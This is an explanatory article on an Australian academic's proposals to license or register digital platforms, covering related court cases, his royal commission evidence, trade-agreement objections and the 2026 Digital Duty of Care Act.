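In 2025 Nicholls and three Sydney colleagues proposed changes to the industry's voluntary code on misinformation. They thought the code confused two kinds of harm. The first is harm to individuals, such as injury from trying a false cure, which they wanted platforms to prevent by moderating content. The second comes from a steady flow of poor information, which can make it harder for everyone to know what to believe even if no single post is dangerous. For this, they wanted platforms to contribute to monitoring of the whole system, using "personas" to measure the quality of information. Researchers using this method usually create profiles of different types of user and record what each one sees. This lets them study a platform without collecting real people's browsing histories, but the results depend on how lifelike the profiles are.

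*The Digital Climate Footprint*, his 2025 report on data centres, linked the growth of AI to risks for Australian bees and other pollinators. Data centres use a lot of electricity, and emissions from generating it contribute to climate change, which affects plants and insects. Each step is plausible, but it is very hard to tell how much of the harm to a particular species comes from data centres. On 8 May 2026, Nicholls and Deanna D'Alessandro, another Sydney professor, gave evidence to a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry into data centres. They later answered the committee's supplementary questions in writing.

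### Suing over addictive apps

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent over the design of Instagram and YouTube, and awarded a young user $6 million. American law generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post. Her lawyers avoided that protection by challenging features such as infinite scrolling instead of the content.

Nicholls told *Ruminants* that an Australian claimant might have an easier route. Australian consumer law treats software as a product, and a manufacturer that was not careless is still liable for harm caused by a defective product. He suggested a class action arguing that an addictive app has a design fault, and gave it "a good prospect of success". The claim would have to concern the app, because a website used through a browser is a service. He expected much smaller payouts than in America.

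The argument is ingenious but untried. Under Australian law, a product has a safety defect if it is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. Meta could reply that an app that holds people's attention is working as intended, and that everyone knows it. The claimants would also have to show that the app caused their illness, which is hard because many other things affect a teenager's mental health. Nicholls acknowledged that the case would need expert witnesses.

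He preferred simple changes to the apps, such as a five-minute break every two hours and an end to infinite scrolling, which he compared to measures against poker machine addiction. He thought Australia's ban on social media for under-16s would never work perfectly but would probably reduce harm. Citing the eSafety Commissioner's survey of parents, he said about two-thirds of the children who had used social media before the ban were still using it. But some of the reasons were easy to fix, such as platforms letting children retake an age check until they passed.

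The discussion of AI in the interview was mainly about deepfakes. Fake videos of Norman Swan, a well-known Australian doctor and broadcaster, have shown him recommending treatments he does not endorse. Nicholls wanted people in Swan's position to be able to sue in Australia, without having to go to an American court as Forrest did.

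## The proposal to license or register digital platforms

In November 2024, a parliamentary committee called for a duty of care on social media companies and stronger enforcement against foreign-owned ones (The New Daily, 2024). The following September, Nicholls (2025) described the Australian rules as a sometimes contradictory "patchwork" in *Question B*, a paper on platforms' liability for their users' infringements. His report of 4 February 2026, *Australia's Right to Regulate Technology*, proposed a replacement.

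### The case for licences

Nicholls (2026) began by noting that banks, telephone companies, broadcasters, energy suppliers and builders all need a licence or registration to operate in Australia, but a social network with millions of Australian users does not. He called this "a profound anomaly" and argued that access to the Australian market should be a privilege that depends on obeying the law and keeping users safe.

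The comparison with banks and broadcasters is weaker than he suggests. Banks need licences because their customers could lose their savings, and broadcasters first needed them because radio spectrum was scarce. Newspapers need no licence, and a platform is like a newspaper in some ways and a telephone company in others. His practical argument, that regulators struggle to enforce existing laws, is more persuasive.

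Platform groups divide their work among companies in several countries. When a regulator sues one of these companies, the company can argue that the conduct took place abroad or that another company in the group was in control. Nicholls wrote that these arguments come up especially in disputes about algorithms and cross-border data, and that publicly funded courts spend a lot of time on them.

He proposed requiring each group to designate a "principal entity", a company legally liable for what all the related companies do. The law would also apply expressly to conduct abroad that affects Australians. Otherwise a licence might bind only a local subsidiary that sells advertising and has no say in how the product works, a problem the ACCC had also pointed out.

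Australia's federal parliament can make laws only on subjects the Constitution allows. Nicholls relied mainly on the parliament's powers over telecommunications, corporations, and trade and commerce, and used the external affairs power as support. The corporations power is the most direct because it expressly covers foreign corporations.

A licence would also make a digital duty of care enforceable. This duty, which Delia Rickard's independent review of the Online Safety Act had also recommended, would legally require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to their users. Nicholls thought it would remain an abstract principle unless a regulator could check compliance continuously. His licence conditions would require a platform to assess risks, maintain adequate staff and systems, report on its algorithms and moderation, and let users ask for a human to review a decision.

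If a platform's risk assessment found that its software recommended extreme diet videos to teenagers, the licence conditions would require the platform to fix the problem and report on the result. The regulator could step in before anyone proved that a particular child had been harmed. Penalties would rise in stages, up to suspension or loss of the licence. But taking away Instagram's licence would also punish millions of Australians who use it lawfully, so a regulator would rarely want to go that far, and the intermediate penalties would matter most in practice.

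Nicholls cited laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea as evidence that licensing was feasible. These laws are better evidence for registration than for licensing. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, requires a platform with no base in the EU to appoint a legal representative there, whom regulators can hold liable, but the platform does not need permission to operate. Licensing has some support in Australia, where Brookes reported in *Experts back licensing regime for platform giants* that some experts backed a proposal to make companies such as Meta and Google hold a licence and fund an independent regulator.

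### What the court cases show

Nicholls gave several examples of slow enforcement. In each of them, the foreign company eventually had to answer in Australia.

In 2014 the ACCC sued Valve, the American company behind the online games shop Steam, over its statements about refunds. Valve had no staff or offices in Australia and argued that the law of Washington State governed its contracts. In 2016 the Federal Court held that Australian consumer law applied and fined Valve $3 million. Valve lost its appeal in 2017.

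Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, sued Apple in Australia in November 2020 over the rules of its app store. Apple had the case paused because Epic's contract required disputes to go to a Californian court, but an appeal court let the case continue in 2021. Epic also sued Google. In August 2025 the Federal Court found that Apple and Google had both misused their market power. The court also gave judgment at the same time in *Anthony v Apple*, a related class action.

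The Meta case best supports Nicholls's argument. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, obtained Facebook users' data through a personality quiz. Australia's information commissioner sued in March 2020, and Facebook's American parent spent three years disputing whether it carried on business in Australia. It lost at first instance and on appeal, and the case settled for $50 million in December 2024. Nicholls counted nine years from the harm in 2015 to the settlement. But about five of those years passed before the commissioner sued, and a licence would not have made the commissioner sue sooner.

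The cases therefore show that Australian law can reach foreign platforms, but slowly and at great expense.

Collecting a fine can be harder than winning the case. Courts generally do not enforce another country's penalties, so a company with no assets in Australia may be able to ignore an Australian fine. Valve and Meta earned enough from Australians to have a good reason to comply, but some companies have no such reason. When the Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion, a federal inquiry, approached platforms in 2026, X and Telegram did not reply. A man claiming to act for Gab, a fringe social network, told the inquiry that the company would "publish what it likes when it likes", according to ChannelNews' *Social Media Giants Accused Of Ignoring Antisemitism Royal Commission*.

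### Registration as a first step

Readers of the February report told Nicholls that governments would be more willing to consider licensing if there were a simpler first step. In June, Nicholls (2026), in *Supplementary Report*, offered registration as an alternative. He insisted that it must secure three things:

- an entity in Australia that can sue and that others can sue;
- a link between that entity and the products and services the platform provides in Australia;
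- an assurance that the entity can pay for the consequences of any legal or regulatory action.

A licensing authority has to decide whether each company is fit to operate, write conditions for it and supervise it, while a registrar only has to check that the company has supplied the required details and proof of funds. Registration is therefore quicker to set up and gives officials less power over what a platform does. But it does not create a duty of care, so safety rules have to come from another law.

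An invented social network called Wren shows the difference. Wren Inc., in California, owns the software and decides what appears in users' feeds. Australian users have a contract with Wren Ireland. Wren Australia sells advertising from a Sydney office and has assets of $8 million. The group's worldwide revenue is $20 billion a year. A regulator believes that Wren's feed has broken Australian law and wants a fine of 5% of that revenue, or $1 billion. In the registration column, Wren has named its Australian subsidiary as both its local entity and its principal entity.

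| | Present law | Registration |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to sue | The regulator has to find out which company controls the feed, and may need to sue all three | It sues Wren Australia, which is liable for the whole group's conduct |
| Starting the case | Wren Inc. can dispute whether it carries on business in Australia | The regulator serves the papers in Sydney |
| Proving the breach | The regulator needs evidence from engineers and records in California | The same |
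| Collecting the fine | Wren Australia has $8 million, and courts abroad may refuse to enforce the rest | The regulator claims on the funds or guarantee behind the registration |

Registration would remove the kind of argument that took three years in the Meta case, but it would do little to speed up the trial or any appeal about whether Wren had broken the law.

The amount of the guarantee would be contentious. If it had to cover the largest possible fine, Wren would need $1 billion in security for a subsidiary worth $8 million. A bank would charge a large fee for that. A promise from Wren Inc. would be cheaper, but the regulator might have to go to an American court to enforce it. A guarantee of $50 million would be easier to provide and would cover most ordinary claims, but not fines large enough to matter to a company of Wren's size.

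### Evidence to the royal commission

Nicholls gave evidence to the Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion on 1 July 2026, during hearings on online hate and the rules meant to control it. His expert report is Exhibit 3-222 in the commission's *Hearing Day 3* (2026). He proposed a licence tied to the duty of care, according to Dowling (2026) in *Royal commission told US politics and Elon Musk are fuelling online hate*. Every social media service would have to register with the ACMA, nominate an Australian entity with a local address, file a certificate showing that it could pay penalties, and designate a principal entity.

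These requirements closely resemble the registration scheme in his June supplement, but add the threat of blocking a service that does not comply. The ACMA is a sensible choice to keep the register, since it already regulates telecommunications. The exhibits listed with his report include a 2025 telecommunications bill, which provided for an ACMA register of phone and internet providers. But the eSafety Commissioner enforces online safety law, so the two regulators would have to agree on when a safety breach should exclude a platform from the Australian market.

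The exhibits also include 27 Federal Court decisions in cases against Telstra and another internet provider, TPG. Film, television and music companies brought most of the cases to make internet providers block foreign piracy sites, and one case concerned a site that sold essays to students. The decisions show that Australian courts and internet providers already know how to block a website. Blocking a large social network is much more serious than blocking a pirate site, because most of what people post on a social network is lawful. Users can also get around a block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country.

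Blocking is the only part of the plan likely to affect a company like Gab, which could refuse to register. The other requirements work best on companies that want to stay in Australia and have money to lose there.

Rintoul reported in *Holocaust jokes ‘normalised’ on apps but policing tech giants remains tough* that Nicholls also called for senior technology managers to be personally liable. A large company may treat a fine as a business expense, but a manager who risks a personal penalty has more reason to insist on safety. But the managers who design a feed usually work overseas, so a badly written rule could make an Australian sales director liable for a feed they had no control over.

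Nicholls proposed limits on the algorithmic amplification of harmful posts, in which software shows a post to people who did not ask for it. He told the commission that a platform able to amplify a post can also stop amplifying it, so that it spreads only when individuals share it directly. A user with 200 followers could still send them a hateful post, for example, but the platform would not recommend it to 200,000 strangers. This restricts speech less than deletion does, but it is harder for the person who posted it to notice and challenge. Nicholls would also apply some such controls to "borderline material", which can include lawful opinions.

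### The trade agreement

Dowling objected to the plan because, he reported, Australia's free trade agreement with the United States bars it from forcing American companies operating in Australia to have an Australian address. Nicholls's second requirement is an Australian entity with an Australian address.

The rule would apply equally to Facebook, the Chinese-founded TikTok and any Australian social network. That would be a good answer to a complaint of discrimination, but requiring a local presence from every platform would still breach a ban on such requirements. On Dowling's reading, Australia would need an exception in the agreement, American consent or a different rule.

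A different rule might let a platform appoint an independent agent in Australia, such as a law firm, and provide financial security from abroad. The regulator could then serve legal documents on the agent and claim against the security, and the platform would not need its own office in Australia. Whether the rule complied with the agreement would depend on the wording of both. The rule would also be weaker than Nicholls's plan, since the agent would not run any part of the platform.

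Meta and Google already have Australian subsidiaries, so requiring a local address would change little for them. They would be more concerned about a rule making one company liable for the whole group, which is a separate requirement and raises a different trade question. Even a scheme that complied with the agreement could bring retaliation from Washington, which objected strongly to the government's much milder duty of care bill.

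### Free speech and compliance costs

Most recent public criticism concerned that bill, which Parliament passed in November 2026, rather than Nicholls's plan. Angus Taylor, the opposition leader, called the bill "a blank check for political censorship". David Brat, the American ambassador, said its vague definitions of harm and large fines would push platforms to censor lawful speech, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The opposition had already complained in the Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* that the draft gave the communications minister too much power.

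These criticisms hardly apply to registration, which requires a company to identify itself and show that it can pay, regardless of what its users post. They apply more strongly to licensing, because if a safety condition is vague, a platform that could lose its licence has a stronger reason to delete anything doubtful than one that faces only a fine. One of the exhibits listed with Nicholls's report is a study of the risk of such "overblocking" under a German law on online hate.

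Another of those exhibits is *Lange v Australian Broadcasting Corporation*, a 1997 High Court case on the implied constitutional freedom of political communication. Under *Lange*, a law that burdens political discussion must serve a legitimate purpose and be suited to it. A requirement to name a local entity would probably pass that test easily, but an order blocking a whole social network during an election campaign would be much harder to defend.

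Brat also objected that the bill's costs would fall disproportionately on American companies. Nicholls had argued in February that the cost of good behaviour was a cost of doing business. That is reasonable for a company with billions in revenue, but an American hobby forum with 3,000 Australian members might block them rather than set up a local entity and obtain a financial certificate. The government's draft bill let the minister exempt services that posed little risk or had few Australian users. Nicholls's plan would need a similar exemption, and in his February report he wrote favourably of foreign laws with risk-based thresholds.

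### The Digital Duty of Care Act

On the day Nicholls gave his evidence, Anika Wells, the communications minister, told Parliament that the duty of care was complex and could not be rushed. Her government had already published an issues paper, *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), and it released a draft bill on 8 September. A Senate committee reported on 20 November. The government then made a deal with the Greens, and the bill passed the Senate by 36 votes to 23 and the House of Representatives by 97 to 43, completing its passage on 25 November. Taylor has promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election.

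The new law covers social media, games, apps and AI chatbots. Companies must assess risks in writing every year and let users opt out of algorithmic feeds, according to Smalley's *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (2026). The Greens secured a maximum fine of 5% of global revenue instead of the $109 million the government had proposed. They also won a right for users to sue platforms directly for damages, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026).

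The September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), did not require platforms to be licensed or registered, have a local company or show proof of funds, but it partly provided two of the things Nicholls wanted from registration. The eSafety Commissioner could require a provider to nominate an Australian resident as its contact, and papers given to that person would count as given to the provider. This would make it easier to start a case, but the contact would not be liable for the platform's conduct. The maximum penalty for failing to nominate someone was only one-sixtieth of the penalty for breaching the duty of care.

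The draft also placed the duty on anyone who provided a service or was "in a position to exercise day-to-day control" of it. In the Wren example, that could include the Californian parent as well as the Irish company. This would partly serve the purpose of a principal entity, but the regulator would still have to prove who had control. Under Nicholls's plan, the group would have named the responsible company in advance.

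The draft did not ensure that a platform could pay, which matters more now that the maximum fine is larger and users can sue. Few families can spend five years pursuing a company through the courts, though a regulator may be able to. Families would therefore benefit most from a local company to sue, with money set aside to pay them.

The new law also weakens the case for full licensing because it already subjects platforms to a duty of care, annual risk assessments and large penalties. The registration scheme, which Nicholls proposed as a first step, is most of what remains of his plan. The royal commission has not yet responded to his evidence, and its final report is due on 18 December 2026, according to the Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion (2026).
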